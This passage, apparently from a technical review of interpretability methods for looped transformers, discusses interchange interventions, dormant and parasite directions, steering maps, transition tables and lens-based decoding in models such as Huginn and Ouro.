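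These results suggest two controls for a looped network. One is to run the same search on the network before training and report that score beside the trained network's. The other is to test the map under conditions that were absent from its training. For example, a map trained on swaps after the second and third iterations should still work after the fifth if every iteration stores the variable in the same way. If it fails there, either the map overfitted or the storage changes between iterations. Fitting a map to the fifth iteration alone and testing it on held-out prompts would help distinguish these explanations.

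### Dormant directions

Restricting the map to rotations doesn't remove the danger that a partial patch works through a path the network normally leaves unused. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, write the misleading direction as

v = (v_disconnected + v_dormant) / √2,

where the two parts are perpendicular. The state differs between the two runs along the disconnected part, which has no effect on the output, but not along the dormant part, which could have one.

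Their simplest example is a network that copies its input x. It has three hidden numbers, (x, 0, x), and its output is 2 times the second plus the third. Since the second number is normally 0, the output comes entirely from the third. Suppose the receiver has x = 1 and the donor has x = 5. Patching along the diagonal between the first two numbers changes the receiver's hidden numbers to (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5. This matches the donor's output, even though the patch did not change the third number.

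Makelov and colleagues applied distributed alignment search to GPT-2 on the task of naming the recipient. They found a direction inside a feed-forward layer that seemed to encode the order of the names, although earlier work had concluded that this layer contributes almost nothing. They attribute such cases to the wide middle of feed-forward layers, much of which has no effect on the layer's output. They consider the problem less likely with patches to the residual stream, the running vector to which all layers add. This is some reassurance for looped networks, because the hidden state that one iteration passes to the next is such a vector. A patch just before the output layer is still vulnerable, because that layer ignores most directions.

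Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and regard these effects as facts about distributed representations. They mainly criticize the test that Makelov and colleagues used. That test splits v into a part that the next layer ignores and a part that it responds to, then patches along the second part alone. Makelov and colleagues treat an effect much smaller than that of patching along v as a warning.

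Wu and colleagues apply this test to the third hidden number of the copying network, where (0, 0, 1) is clearly the right direction. The part of this direction that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along that part moves the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so the test rejects the correct direction. The same calculation for the misleading diagonal gives 2.6.

| Direction patched | Full patch | Responsive part only | Responsive part, rescaled to length 1 |
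|---|---|---|---|
| Third number, which the network uses | 5 | 1.8 | 5 |
| Diagonal of the first two, which it does not use | 5 | 2.6 | 5 |

The last column matters because, according to Wu and colleagues, the original code rescales the parts. They expect rescaling to make the test look worse, but in this example it restores the full effect for both directions. The test therefore fails to single out the misleading direction with or without rescaling. The example is extreme because the output responds to only one direction.

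Wu and colleagues also doubt the evidence from GPT-2. In the feed-forward layers, the learned directions had an interchange intervention accuracy of 0.0% to 4.2%, while the model solved 91.6% of the problems. Makelov and colleagues used a different measure, based on how far a patch narrows the gap between the scores of the two names, which can detect a shift even when the answer rarely changes. Wu and colleagues often see accuracies around 85% in their own work, and they read 4% as a failure to find any structure.

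The objection to the measure is sound, and high accuracy on impactful pairs should be a condition for taking any learned direction seriously. In the broader dispute, whether it matters that a path is normally dormant depends on the goal. It may not matter to someone who wants to steer a network, but it does matter to someone who claims that each iteration performs a step in ordinary runs, because a path that those runs never use can't be how the loop computes its answers.

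### Parasite features

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that the problem extends beyond dormant directions. It can arise whenever one direction separates the inputs by some property and another changes the output when the state moves along it. Even if the network doesn't connect the two directions, a learned map can.

Their first case is deliberately absurd. The hypothesised algorithm gives a sentence a singular verb if its subject is a man and a plural verb if it is a woman, so "the woman next to the counter" should continue with "are". No competent model of English does this, but a simplified state with two numbers shows how a map can make a model appear to do it. The first number is −1 for a man and 1 for a woman. The second is −1 in every prompt, and the verb is plural whenever it is above 0. If the receiver is about a man and the donor about a woman, their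 first numbers differ by 2. A patch along a single direction of length 1 can raise the receiver's second number by at most 1, to 0, which isn't enough to make the verb plural. A map that can also stretch can raise it by 4, to 3, which is enough.

Sutter and colleagues prove that an invertible linear map of this sort exists whenever the two directions separate their classes clearly enough. They prove a similar theorem for rotations under stricter conditions. In experiments, they rotated the state and then used a small linear map to stretch only two coordinates. In Pythia-1B, a language model, this was enough for the subject's gender to control the verb's number.

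Their second case is a hypothesis researchers had taken seriously, that a model adding two-digit numbers holds a variable for whether to carry a 1 into the tens. For 27 + 64 = 91 the variable is true, and for 18 + 11 = 29 it is false. Copying its value from the second sum into the first should turn 91 into 81. Llama 3.1 8B solves over 99% of such problems, but rotations had failed to locate the variable. Copying it with the slightly more flexible map produced the predicted answers with high accuracy in some layers.

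Two checks gave evidence against the discovery. Sutter and colleagues moved prompts to many points on the plane of the two learned coordinates and recorded how the output changed. Sums with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal of the plane, but the answer changed along the other. Ordinary prompts all lay in a region where the output stayed the same. By contrast, for the number of a verb's subject, which the model does use, singular and plural prompts lay inside the regions that produce singular and plural verbs.

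Sutter and colleagues also deleted the two coordinates. Accuracy on addition fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% when they deleted random pairs of directions. The model apparently doesn't need this part of the state to add, although they acknowledge that other parts might compensate for the loss. The result also doesn't rule out that the model represents the carry in some non-linear form.

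They treat the dormant paths of Makelov and colleagues as a special case of parasite features. Both directions in a parasite feature may matter in other contexts, so testing whether the next layer ignores one of them would not detect it. They instead ask whether the two directions are causally related in normal computation, which they admit is hard to define.

A loop's intermediate steps can help expose a spurious map between the network and the algorithm. Suppose a map links a donor's property directly to the final answer of a permutation walk. After the patch, the nodes decoded at the following iterations would probably not form a path along the receiver's edges. If the patched value were a genuine variable, it would produce the right next node, the one after that and the answer. The probes that decode these nodes should be trained on unpatched runs, so that the search for the map can't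 influence them. Deleting the learned directions after each iteration should also stop the walk, unless the next iteration can restore the value.

### Writing a plan into a Sokoban agent

An experimenter can also intervene with a linear probe, without a donor run. If the probe scores class k by w_k·g, where g is the network's state, adding αw_k to g raises that score by α‖w_k‖². The experimenter can thus write in a value that no other run supplies and test whether the network uses it.

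Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, combined probes with interventions on a network that plays Sokoban. In this puzzle, a player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8 × 8 grid, and some pushes make the level unsolvable. The network runs its three recurrent layers three times before every move, with the same weights each time. It learned from 250 million moves, without being given an explicit model of the game.

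Bush and colleagues hypothesised that the network plans with two variables for every square: the direction from which the player will next step onto it, and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Each variable has five possible values, the four directions and "never". The labels come from what the agent does in the rest of the game, not from the current board.

The state has 32 numbers per square in each layer, so a probe for one square needs only 160 weights. Probes on the state did far better than probes on the raw board. Adding the eight neighbouring squares to the state probes' input hardly helped, which suggests that the network stores the plan for a square at that square. The decoded arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets, though sometimes with a gap. In individual games, the plan grew forward from boxes and backward from targets at the same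 time, and the network dropped a short route that turned out to be blocked.

Bush and colleagues then altered the plans inside the network and report that the agent formed and carried out the plans they wanted. This is good evidence that the represented plan affects behaviour. The labels alone could not show this, because a probe that predicts future moves might only be detecting habits.

However, this prediction is less specific than one made by swapping a value in an algorithm. Based on how the decoded plans develop, Bush and colleagues describe the planning procedure as resembling a bidirectional search that explores several routes in parallel. A step-by-step test would require a version of that search specifying which arrows should appear after each of the three passes. The experimenter could then write in a single arrow, too far from the player to affect the next move directly, and compare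 the arrows that appear around it after the next pass with those the search predicts.

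## Does every iteration perform the same operation?

A looped transformer applies the same function F at every iteration, but the operation F performs can depend on its input. The hidden state at a position determines which other positions its attention reads from, so the same weights can read from a different part of the prompt when the state changes. For example, the block may follow one edge of a graph for some hidden states and two edges for others. The number of steps k in the condition D(F(h)) = A^k(D(h)) then depends on the state h that enters the iteration.

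### Different speeds from the same recipe

Wu, Hu and Zhang looked for such differences in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*. They applied the logit lens after every iteration of the two-layer networks described earlier, using 5,120 eight-hop queries over cycles of ten nodes. For each iteration, they took the most frequent answer and counted how many nodes it had advanced since the previous iteration.

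| Iterations in training | Seeds | Nodes advanced, from iteration 2 on |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1, 3, 7, 8, 10 | 1 every time |
| 8 | 5, 9 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 0, 0, 0 |
| 8 | 11 | 1, 2, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0, 7, 0, 0 |
| 6 | 3, 5, 7 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 0 |
| 6 | 6 | 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 |

The other four seeds are less regular or have ties. Zhang and colleagues found that the number of training iterations sets the speed on some tasks, but here seeds trained with the same number settled on different speeds. The main text presents the contrast between one and two nodes per iteration as variation within a single model, but the appendix shows that those trajectories come from different seeds. Seed 11 with eight iterations and seed 6 with six are better evidence of variation within a network, because they changed speed partway through the walk.

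These counts describe the most common answer over all queries, so individual walks could differ. A count of 0 means that the decoded node stayed the same, but the state may still have changed.

### Choosing the next target

To test whether the state controls the operation, Wu, Hu and Zhang froze a network and inserted a trained map J before one extra iteration:

h₇ = F(J(h₆)), where J(h) = h(S + PQ) + b.

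Here S is a diagonal matrix, PQ has rank 48 and b is a fixed vector. Unlike the alignment maps of the previous section, J needs no donor run. It changes the vector at each position separately, so it cannot move information about an edge from one position to another.

The network was seed 6, trained with six iterations. After six iterations, its answer to an eight-hop query is a node u. One map was trained to make an extra iteration give the successor of u, and another to make it give the node two hops beyond u. On new graphs, the extra iteration gave the successor in 48.2% of cases with no map, so the network already tended to continue along the path. The one-hop map raised this to 99.6%, and the two-hop map produced the node two hops beyond u in 98.2% of cases. The block's weights were the same throughout, so the difference between one hop and two came from the state.

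### Attention patterns and what they retrieve

An attention head outputs αV, where the pattern α holds the weight on each position and V holds the positions' value vectors. Wu, Hu and Zhang copied either the pattern or the whole output from a donor run into a receiver run.

Suppose the donor is at node C and its prompt contains the edge C→D. The receiver is at node A, and its prompt contains the edges A→B and C→E. Without a patch, the donor answers D and the receiver answers B. If the experimenter copies only the donor's pattern, the receiver's head reads the record for C in the receiver's own prompt, so the answer should be E. If the experimenter copies the whole output, the head supplies D.

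| Patch into the receiver | Head's output | Predicted answer | Graph networks | Ouro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern | α(donor) · V(receiver) | E | 77.8% | 71.1% |
| Output | α(donor) · V(donor) | D | 80.9% | 93.8% |

The graph figures are averages over three networks, with one selected head patched in each, and count only pairs in which both runs decoded correctly before the patch. The pattern result is also evidence about the update, because the receiver followed its own edge from C, a node it had not reached. Sesodia and colleagues, by contrast, mostly failed to make a network continue a donor's walk along the receiver's edges. The pattern result covers only a single lookup, since the patch came in the last iteration.

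The last column comes from a version of Ouro with 2.6 billion parameters. Each prompt contains ten sentences such as "Alice passes the letter to Bob" and asks who has the letter after a given number of transfers. Wu, Hu and Zhang fine-tuned the model on one to four transfers with four iterations, froze it, and trained a map on one to eight transfers. They applied the map before iterations 2, 3 and 4. The model answered 251 of 256 eight-transfer questions correctly with the map and none without it.

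In the graph networks, the experimenters also ran the one-hop and two-hop maps on the same input and swapped the attention patterns of the block's second layer between the two runs. Copying the two-hop pattern into the one-hop run raised the share of two-hop answers from 0.1% to 65.9%. The reverse copy raised the share of one-hop answers from 0.5% to 78.5%. For seed 6, the shares reached only 45.4% and 60.9%. The experimenters had selected the three networks because they showed both speeds, so the networks are not a random sample.

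An attention pattern determines where a head reads, and that location can itself be the result of a long computation, as the Ouro experiment shows. When the experimenters copied the patterns of 16 heads from the steered run into the unsteered run at the fourth iteration, the unsteered run answered 248 of 256 requests correctly. It had not followed the eight transfers itself, so the copied patterns apparently gave it the location of the right sentence. Copying the steered values alone, or patterns from an unrelated prompt, another iteration or other heads, gave no correct answers. Attention is therefore one route by which the steered state affects the answer, but the experiment doesn't show how the network found where to read.

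### Using a map repeatedly

If a map made the block perform a clean algorithm step, it would still work when applied repeatedly. Wu, Hu and Zhang reused the maps on seed 6 for eight further iterations without retraining them, and compared each answer with the node that the requested hops should reach. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Maps applied | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
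| One-hop map each time | 99.6 | 93.6 | 57.9 | 20.5 | 9.7 |
| Two-hop map each time | 98.0 | 68.1 | 23.4 | 10.8 | 10.6 |
| Random mixtures of the two | 99.0 | 78.9 | 39.7 | 12.3 | 10.1 |

Chance accuracy is 10%. If every use of the one-hop map failed independently in 0.4% of cases, three uses would succeed 98.8% of the time. Accuracy fell much faster than that, which suggests that the first steered iteration leaves a state unlike those on which the map was trained. The order of the hops also affected accuracy, although it makes no difference in the algorithm. One hop followed by two reached the right node in 65.3% of cases, and two followed by one in 74.5%.

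Training a map for repeated use delays the problem. In twelve networks for cycles of eight nodes, maps trained to continue the walk through iteration 16 were right in 97.4% of cases over iterations 9 to 16, but in only 35.1% over iterations 17 to 32. These experiments show control over the next iteration or two, and longer control only within the iterations the map was trained on.

### Does the map select an operation or supply one?

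Wu, Hu and Zhang conclude that J selects operations that the block has already learned and does not create new ones. Their main evidence is a comparison of five pairs of networks. Both members of a pair started from identical weights and saw the same training inputs, all of which asked for eight hops in eight iterations. One member received a loss only on the final answer. The other also received a loss after each earlier iteration t for predicting the node t hops from the start:

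L_stepwise = ℓ₈ + (1/7)(ℓ₁ + … + ℓ₇),

where ℓ_t is the prediction loss after iteration t. They then froze all ten networks and trained maps of the same form for staying at the answer, advancing one hop and advancing two.

| Training | Map | Stay | One hop | Two hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | none | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Every iteration | none | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Final answer only | trained for the target | 100% | 66.5% | 50.5% |
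| Every iteration | trained for the target | 100% | 100% | 13.2% |

In all five pairs, the networks trained to make exactly one hop per iteration could hardly be made to take two. If the map had performed the walk itself, it should have done about equally well on both kinds of network.

Comparing the unsteered speeds of the six-iteration networks with the results of using the same map twice gives further support.

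| Seed | Nodes advanced without a map, iterations 2 to 6 | One-hop map twice | Two-hop map twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 0 | 22.8% | 97.8% |
| 5 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 0 | 17.7% | 84.6% |
| 7 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 0 | 19.8% | 91.7% |
| 4 | 2, 8, 0, 7, 1 | 83.2% | 28.8% |
| 6 | 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 | 93.6% | 68.0% |

The three networks that normally advanced two nodes at a time were easy to steer by two nodes and hard to steer by one. Five networks is a small sample, but if the map itself were producing the walk, there would be no reason for the ease of steering to depend on how far a network normally advances.

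The map alone also fails to produce the answers. Applying the output layer right after the second map, before the block had run, gave 0.66% correct answers, compared with 78.9% after the block. On tasks such as repeated doubling, a loop made from the language model Qwen3-8B likewise depended on both the map and the block. After four steered iterations, the loop answered 89.7% of the longer requests when it ran four more iterations with both, 28.6% with the block alone, and 31.3% with the map alone.

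These controls show that the block is necessary, but not that it performs an operation it had learned. A linear map could turn a learned lookup into a new operation. Suppose the vector for an edge record stores the edge's start in one set of directions and its end in another. A map that exchanged the two would make the same lookup return a node's predecessor, even if the network had never walked backward in training. For ten nodes, a rank-48 matrix is easily large enough for this exchange. The map could also extract a node that the network had already computed and stored in h₆, in which case the extra iteration would not need to take two hops.

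In another experiment, Wu, Hu and Zhang show that a map can add something the frozen network lacked. They trained a network to follow chains of one to three relations among 64 entities. Each relation is a fixed permutation of the entities, so the network stores it in its weights. On chains of 4 to 16 relations, the frozen network's accuracy was 2.5%, close to chance. A map trained on these lengths raised it to 99.9%. The block could already apply a relation but could not keep doing so, and the map supplied whatever the state needed for the next application. On chains longer than those the map was trained on, accuracy fell to 85.7% at 19 relations and to chance above 24.

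The second Ouro experiment can be read in a similar way. The model had to delete neighbouring antonyms from a list of words, one pair at a time, and name the pair removed at a given deletion. Two copies of the model learned up to four deletions in four iterations. The first had a loss only on the requested pair at the last iteration, while the second had to name the next deleted pair after every iteration. Neither could answer for deletions five to eight. A map trained on requests for up to eight deletions brought accuracy on those later deletions to 98.0% for the first copy and 7.8% for the second. The first copy already found the fourth deletion by the third iteration, so it may have had a faster method that the map could extend. The second had learned one deletion per iteration, so four iterations were too few. The experiment used only one model per training method, so it can't distinguish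 the effect of the training method from chance differences between training runs.

Wu, Hu and Zhang note that a failed map does not rule out other interventions that would succeed, so the low scores are weaker evidence than the high ones. The most direct control would be to train the same kind of map on a block with random weights, because *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* showed how much flexible maps can achieve on such networks. Another would be to train maps for operations that the network had no reason to learn, such as the backward hop. If these maps failed while the maps for one or two forward hops worked, that would justify the word "select". Wu, Hu and Zhang report neither control.

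### Transition tables

A transition table describes what the block does in ordinary runs, whereas the steering experiments show what it can be made to do. To build the table, the experimenter assigns each hidden state to one of a few groups, then counts how often one iteration takes a state from group i to group j. If the groups correspond to the algorithm's variables, the table should reproduce the algorithm's rule.

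Kaissis, Mildenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers*, made such a table for a network that computes the parity of a bit string. The network repeats a single layer n times for n bits, with input injection. After training on strings of up to about 20 bits, it solved every 40-bit test string. Their main method estimates how much each training example influenced the network's result and divides this influence among the iterations. On the alternating string 0101…, the influence rose and fell with a period of four iterations, which suggested a cycle in the hidden state.

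They then recorded the vector at the answer position after every iteration. Vectors four iterations apart had an average cosine similarity of about 0.95. A clustering method sorted the vectors into four groups, and after a short start the network moved through the groups in a nearly fixed cycle. This is what a bit-by-bit computation would produce, because the pair formed by the current bit and the running parity also repeats every four bits:

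| Bits read | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current bit | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Running parity | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

To test the idea, Kaissis and colleagues replaced the output layer with a lookup table from groups to parities, which they filled in using 256 alternating strings. The table gave the correct parity for all new alternating strings, including ones longer than any in training, and for about 93% of the 40-bit test strings.

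The perfect score on alternating strings is weak evidence, though. A network that merely counted its iterations modulo four would visit four groups in the same order, and the parity of 0101… depends only on its length modulo four, so the lookup table would be right for every such string. The 93% is much better evidence that the groups depend on the bits. All those strings have the same length, so a counter would end in the same group each time and be right on about half of them. However, the lookup table replaced only the output layer, and the network still ran every iteration. Nobody used the transition table itself to predict where the state would go on a new string.

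A stricter test uses a separate transition table for each value of the next bit. For running parity, a 0 should leave the parity group unchanged and a 1 should switch it. The experimenter should fix the groups on one set of strings, count the transitions on another, and compare the tables across iterations. The network applies the same rule throughout if the tables match, and any differences show where the operation changes. If a row divides its probability between two groups, the network could be mixing two speeds, or the groups could omit information that the update depends on. In the second case, knowing the previous group as well as the current one would improve the prediction of the next.

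A table can also look right without any learning. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) trained small transformers without loops on sequences from a random process with four hidden states. It grouped the networks' vectors and compared the transitions from one position to the next with the true process, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is 0 for a perfect match. When the symbols revealed the hidden state clearly, the trained networks had a divergence of 0.114, against 0.379 for a control with shuffled groups. But an untrained network had a divergence of 0.120, so nearly all of the apparent structure came from the input and the architecture. With less revealing symbols, training made a clearer difference, with a divergence of 0.221 for trained networks and 0.271 for untrained ones.

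Like other observations, transition counts from ordinary runs can also come from a network that replays a stored route. Writing a group into the state addresses this problem. In the easier condition, X replaced a vector with the average vector of a chosen group. The divergence between the network's prediction and the one implied by that group fell from 0.785 to 0.323, while the average of a wrong group raised it to 0.938. A similar test in a loop would place the average of group i in the state after iteration t and check whether the next iteration leads to the group expected from the table. Repeating the test with a vector from a real donor in group i would be a useful check.

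### Iteration embeddings

Sesodia and colleagues add an iteration marker τ_t, also called an iteration embedding, to the state h, so the update is F(h + τ_t). This has the same form as a steering map that only adds a constant, except that the constant changes with t and the network learns it during ordinary training. The number of steps can then depend on the iteration as well as on the state, k = k(h, t).

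If a looped network's rule varies with the iteration, a transition table that pools all iterations would mix different rules, so the experimenter needs one table for each t. To test whether the iteration embedding or the state determines the operation, the experimenter can keep the state at iteration 5 but replace the embedding with the one from iteration 3. If the operation changes to the one usually seen at iteration 3, the embedding determines it, and if it stays the same, the state does. A loop with embeddings also has no trained embedding for iterations beyond the training range, so a failure there may come from the missing embedding rather than a faulty rule.

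A network without the embedding can still treat iterations differently, because its state can record how many have passed, as the growing vectors in Sharma and Vu's models could. Kaissis and colleagues suggest that a looped chat model with 328 million parameters and no embedding also holds a counter. On mathematical word problems, the last iteration usually accounted for at least half of the measured influence, whether the model ran for a few iterations or 16. They infer that the model can represent which iterations are the last four.

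This inference is doubtful. Unless the model receives the total number of iterations as an input, its state after iteration 4 is the same whether it will stop there or continue to 16. A counter could record how many iterations have passed, but not how many remain. The influence measure is computed backward from the loss, so if the gradient shrinks by a similar factor at each iteration, the last iterations will have the most influence at any length, even without a counter. Moving a state from iteration 2 to iteration 5 of another run on the same prompt would not reveal a counter, because without an iteration embedding the block could get the iteration number only from the state being moved. To test for a counter, the experimenter would have to find the direction that encodes the count, change the state only along that direction, and see whether the next operation changes.

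## What do these tests show in looped language models?

Most of the tests so far depend on tasks for which the experimenter can write down the correct value of every variable after every step. Ordinary text rarely allows this. For example, when a language model continues a news story, no algorithm specifies what its hidden state should contain after the third iteration. Sesodia and colleagues say this is partly why earlier studies of looped language models did not settle whether each iteration carries out a step of an algorithm.

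### What changes with ordinary text

Even a simple arithmetic problem can have more than one trace. To work out (9 + 8) × 2, one method adds first and gets 17 and then 34, while another doubles each number and adds 18 and 16. An experimenter who looks only for 17 would miss a model that uses the second method. Accepting any number that appears in some valid solution doesn't help much, because a longer word problem has so many valid solutions that most small numbers would qualify.

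Answers also often take several tokens. The state just before the answer only has to predict the first token, so a model might produce the 3 of 34 before it has worked out the 4. In free text, the model can also write the answer as a word or put it in the middle of a sentence.

Many looped language models have untied layers before the loop, called the prelude, and after it, called the coda. The prelude could complete a step before the first iteration, and the coda could complete one after the last, so the number of steps may differ from the number of iterations even if each iteration does exactly one. The coda also makes the logit lens less reliable on the loop's states, because the output layer is trained to decode vectors only after the coda has transformed them.

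Some tests work on any text. An experimenter can patch the hidden state between two runs to see whether later iterations use it, or record when the predicted token stops changing, as Logan did. Skip and similarity tests also work on any text, but they reveal little about a loop that has already settled. The commuting condition and interchange interventions can't be applied to arbitrary text because they need an algorithm's prediction to compare with.

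Researchers usually test these models on small word problems whose intermediate steps are known. Wu, Hu and Zhang, for example, asked Ouro who holds a letter after several transfers. The results are evidence of how a model handles such problems, but it may handle other tasks differently.

### Two ways to decode Huginn

*Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) looked for hidden steps in Huginn, a looped language model with 3.5 billion parameters. Huginn has two prelude layers, a looped block of four layers (R1 to R4), and two coda layers. The first iteration starts from random numbers, and every iteration also receives the prelude's output.

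Huginn correctly answered only 19% of 2,000 questions such as "What is (9 + 8) * 2?" when instructed to give only the answer. It ran 16 iterations, so each question passed through 68 layers.

They decoded the state after each layer with the logit lens and with what they call the coda lens, which sends the state through the two coda layers before the output layer. For 100 questions, they recorded how highly each method ranked the token the model finally produced, and how many of the method's top five tokens could begin a whole number.

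The logit lens and the coda lens gave opposite results. With the logit lens, many of the top tokens after R1, R2 and R3 were numbers, but almost none were after R4. With the coda lens, nearly all the top tokens after R4 were numbers, but almost none were after R1 and R2. In one example, the logit lens decoded a state after R4 as "friendships" and "impulse", and the coda lens decoded it as 6, 5, 1, 7 and 2. After R1, the coda lens gave words such as "answer" and "clarification".

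The pattern repeated at every iteration. Lu and colleagues suggest that R4 is unusual because its output has to serve both the coda and the next pass through R1. Experimenters therefore have to choose a lens separately for each layer. A logit lens applied only at the end of each iteration, where Sesodia and colleagues applied theirs, would have shown almost no numbers in Huginn.

### The ranks of intermediate results

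For the main test, Lu and colleagues kept 67 questions that Huginn answered correctly and whose intermediate and final results were different single digits, such as 6 and 7 for 2 × 3 + 1. They tracked the ranks of both tokens across iterations, using the logit lens after R3 and the coda lens after R4, where each worked best. If the model computed the results in order, 6 should have reached the top rank before 7.

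The tokens for the intermediate and final results both rose quickly in rank in the first few iterations, and the final result ranked higher on average. Lu and colleagues report that the two swapped places around iteration 6 in most examples. They suggest that the model might be re-evaluating its answer, though they leave the question open. They conclude that there is little evidence of a hidden chain of steps, but that their tools may have missed one.

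The design would probably have missed a short chain of steps, because the model could have completed both steps of the problem within one four-layer iteration. The baseline, the rank of the word "the", was also too easy to beat. A model that predicted only that the answer was a digit would rank all ten digits far above "the". The rank of a digit that is neither the intermediate nor the final result would have been a better baseline.

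They also measured accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. Without written reasoning, Huginn solved 3.11% with 4 iterations, 4.78% with 16 and 4.93% with 32. More iterations, up to 256, didn't raise the score further. With written reasoning it solved 24.87%, or 38.13% under more lenient scoring. Extra iterations evidently don't replace written steps in this model. These scores are only weak evidence about how the iterations work, since a model could run an algorithm on short problems and still fail on these.

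### Would probes have found more?

Sesodia and colleagues suggest that the result may be weak because the logit lens missed a chain in Huginn that a probe would detect. In several seeds of the permutation networks, probes found hops that the lens had missed, and Lu and colleagues trained no probes.

The logit lens has similar problems in ordinary transformers. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that the lens systematically gives some tokens more probability than the final layer does. In two of the models, the lens's top token was often the input token in more than half of the layers.

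Training is the other part of the explanation. Huginn's developers sampled a new number of iterations for each training update and backpropagated the error through only the last eight. Sesodia and colleagues trained each network with a fixed number of iterations on a task that has a correct node at every hop. They do not claim that a staircase would form without these conditions, so Huginn may have no chain for probes to find.

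The explanation is plausible, but Sesodia and colleagues did not test it on Huginn. The coda lens also weakens it somewhat, because the coda is the model's own decoder for the loop's output. A probe study would have to hold out some first steps for testing, since two digits and one of three operations give at most 300 combinations.

### Loops that settle into a cycle

Blayney and colleagues give a reason to expect different readings from different layers. Suppose that a block has two layers, B₁ and B₂, and reaches a fixed point X:

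B₂(B₁(X)) = X.

Let Y = B₁(X) be the state between the layers. Applying B₁ to both sides gives

B₁(B₂(Y)) = Y.

The state after the first layer has therefore also stopped changing from one iteration to the next, but Y can be very different from X. In a longer block, the state can trace a closed cycle, with a separate fixed point after each layer. The oscillation that Lu and colleagues found between R3 and R4 could continue indefinitely in a model where each layer's output no longer changes between iterations. Testing whether a variable is advancing requires comparing the same layer at successive iterations.

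Blayney and colleagues tested this in four looped language models, using 256 mathematics problems with their written solutions. They ran each model for 128 iterations and measured how far each earlier state was from the final one.

| Model | Layers before, in and after the loop | Iterations in training | Settles into a cycle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn, 3.5 billion parameters | 2, 4, 2 | 32 | Yes, quickly |
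| Llama converted to a loop, 1 billion | 4, 6, 4 | 32 | Yes, quickly |
| Parcae, 770 million | 6, 6, 6 | 8 | Yes, quickly |
| Ouro, 1.4 billion | 0, 24, 0 | 4 | No, keeps drifting |

The figures for Huginn and the converted Llama are the nominal settings. Almost every token settled. In Huginn, about 0.02% of tokens did not, for example because they orbited between states, and a long system prompt raised this share to 0.14%. Blayney and colleagues chose the thresholds for this count by eye and warn that the exact figures depend on them.

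They also measured how widely each layer's attention spreads. The score is 0 if each position attends to only one position and 1 if it attends equally to every position it can attend to. The scores rose and fell across the layers in the same pattern in every iteration. In Ouro, that pattern resembled the one across all the layers of an ordinary Llama model, and in the converted Llama it matched the middle layers of the original. Huginn's pattern did not match that of any ordinary model they knew of.

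This supports a weaker claim than one algorithm step per iteration. Layers keep the same general role at each iteration, but the scores don't identify any variable or show that it advances. A loop that repeatedly refined one guess could produce the same sequence. One iteration of Ouro could also contain several steps, because it has 24 layers, as many as some complete language models.

Other measurements do show change across iterations. Blayney and colleagues trained linear probes on Huginn's states to choose the right answer to multiple-choice science questions. The probes' accuracy rose sharply over about the first ten iterations and then levelled off. The loop therefore kept making progress over those iterations, but the improvement is equally consistent with gradual refinement and with a sequence of steps.

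Testing a model beyond its training range can also mislead experimenters. Ouro's attention scores drifted away from their usual sequence at later iterations. To isolate the cause, Blayney and colleagues trained versions of a 140-million-parameter Parcae model in which a single number ρ multiplies the state carried into the next iteration. With ρ = 0.25, the sequence stayed the same far beyond the 16 iterations allowed in training. With ρ = 1, the state kept growing, the sequence drifted and the model predicted text less well. If an unstable model fails a test at iteration 20, the failure may therefore not be evidence of how the model computes at iteration 4.

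### Concepts injected into middle iterations

In *Loop as a Bridge*, Chen, Liu and Shao (2026) tested whether Ouro could detect and identify a concept injected into its hidden state. They built a vector for each of 50 concepts by subtracting the average state for 100 other concepts from the state for that concept. They added the vector to the hidden state during one chosen iteration, at the layer 80% of the way through the block, and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought and what the thought was about. Another language model graded the answers. They ran 64 trials per concept and subtracted the rate of false alarms when they had injected nothing.

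Ouro detected injections more often when they came near the last iteration, but it named the right concept more often only when the injection came in the last iteration. Chen and colleagues conclude that Ouro does not monitor its states continuously across iterations, though they limit this conclusion to this implementation.

The result does not show that the middle iterations do nothing. The injected concept is irrelevant to the question, so the loop may have removed it by recomputing its state from the prompt, as some of Zhang and colleagues' networks repaired swapped values. An injection in the last iteration has only about five layers left to pass through in the 1.4-billion-parameter model, and may push the output directly toward the concept's name. Wu, Hu and Zhang changed Ouro's answers by altering its state before iterations 2, 3 and 4, so the middle iterations mattered at least on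 their task.

Chen and colleagues also ran the models with one to eight iterations, although Ouro was trained with four. With more iterations, the models became better at judging in words whether an answer was correct or safe, but linear probes trained to make the same judgments became slightly worse. Above four iterations, the drift that Blayney and colleagues found might contribute to the probes' decline. A weaker probe also doesn't necessarily mean that the model has lost the information.

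### A model trained to take one step per iteration

Shapiro (2026), in *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model*, converted Qwen2.5-0.5B, an ordinary 24-layer model, into a looped one by repeating its middle 12 layers, and trained it to follow a rule one step per iteration. In Shapiro's example, the prompt says that Ben passes to Max, Max to Eve and Eve to Kai, and asks who comes three places after Ben. During training, Shapiro graded the state after every iteration. It had to give Max after the first, Eve after the second and Kai after the third.

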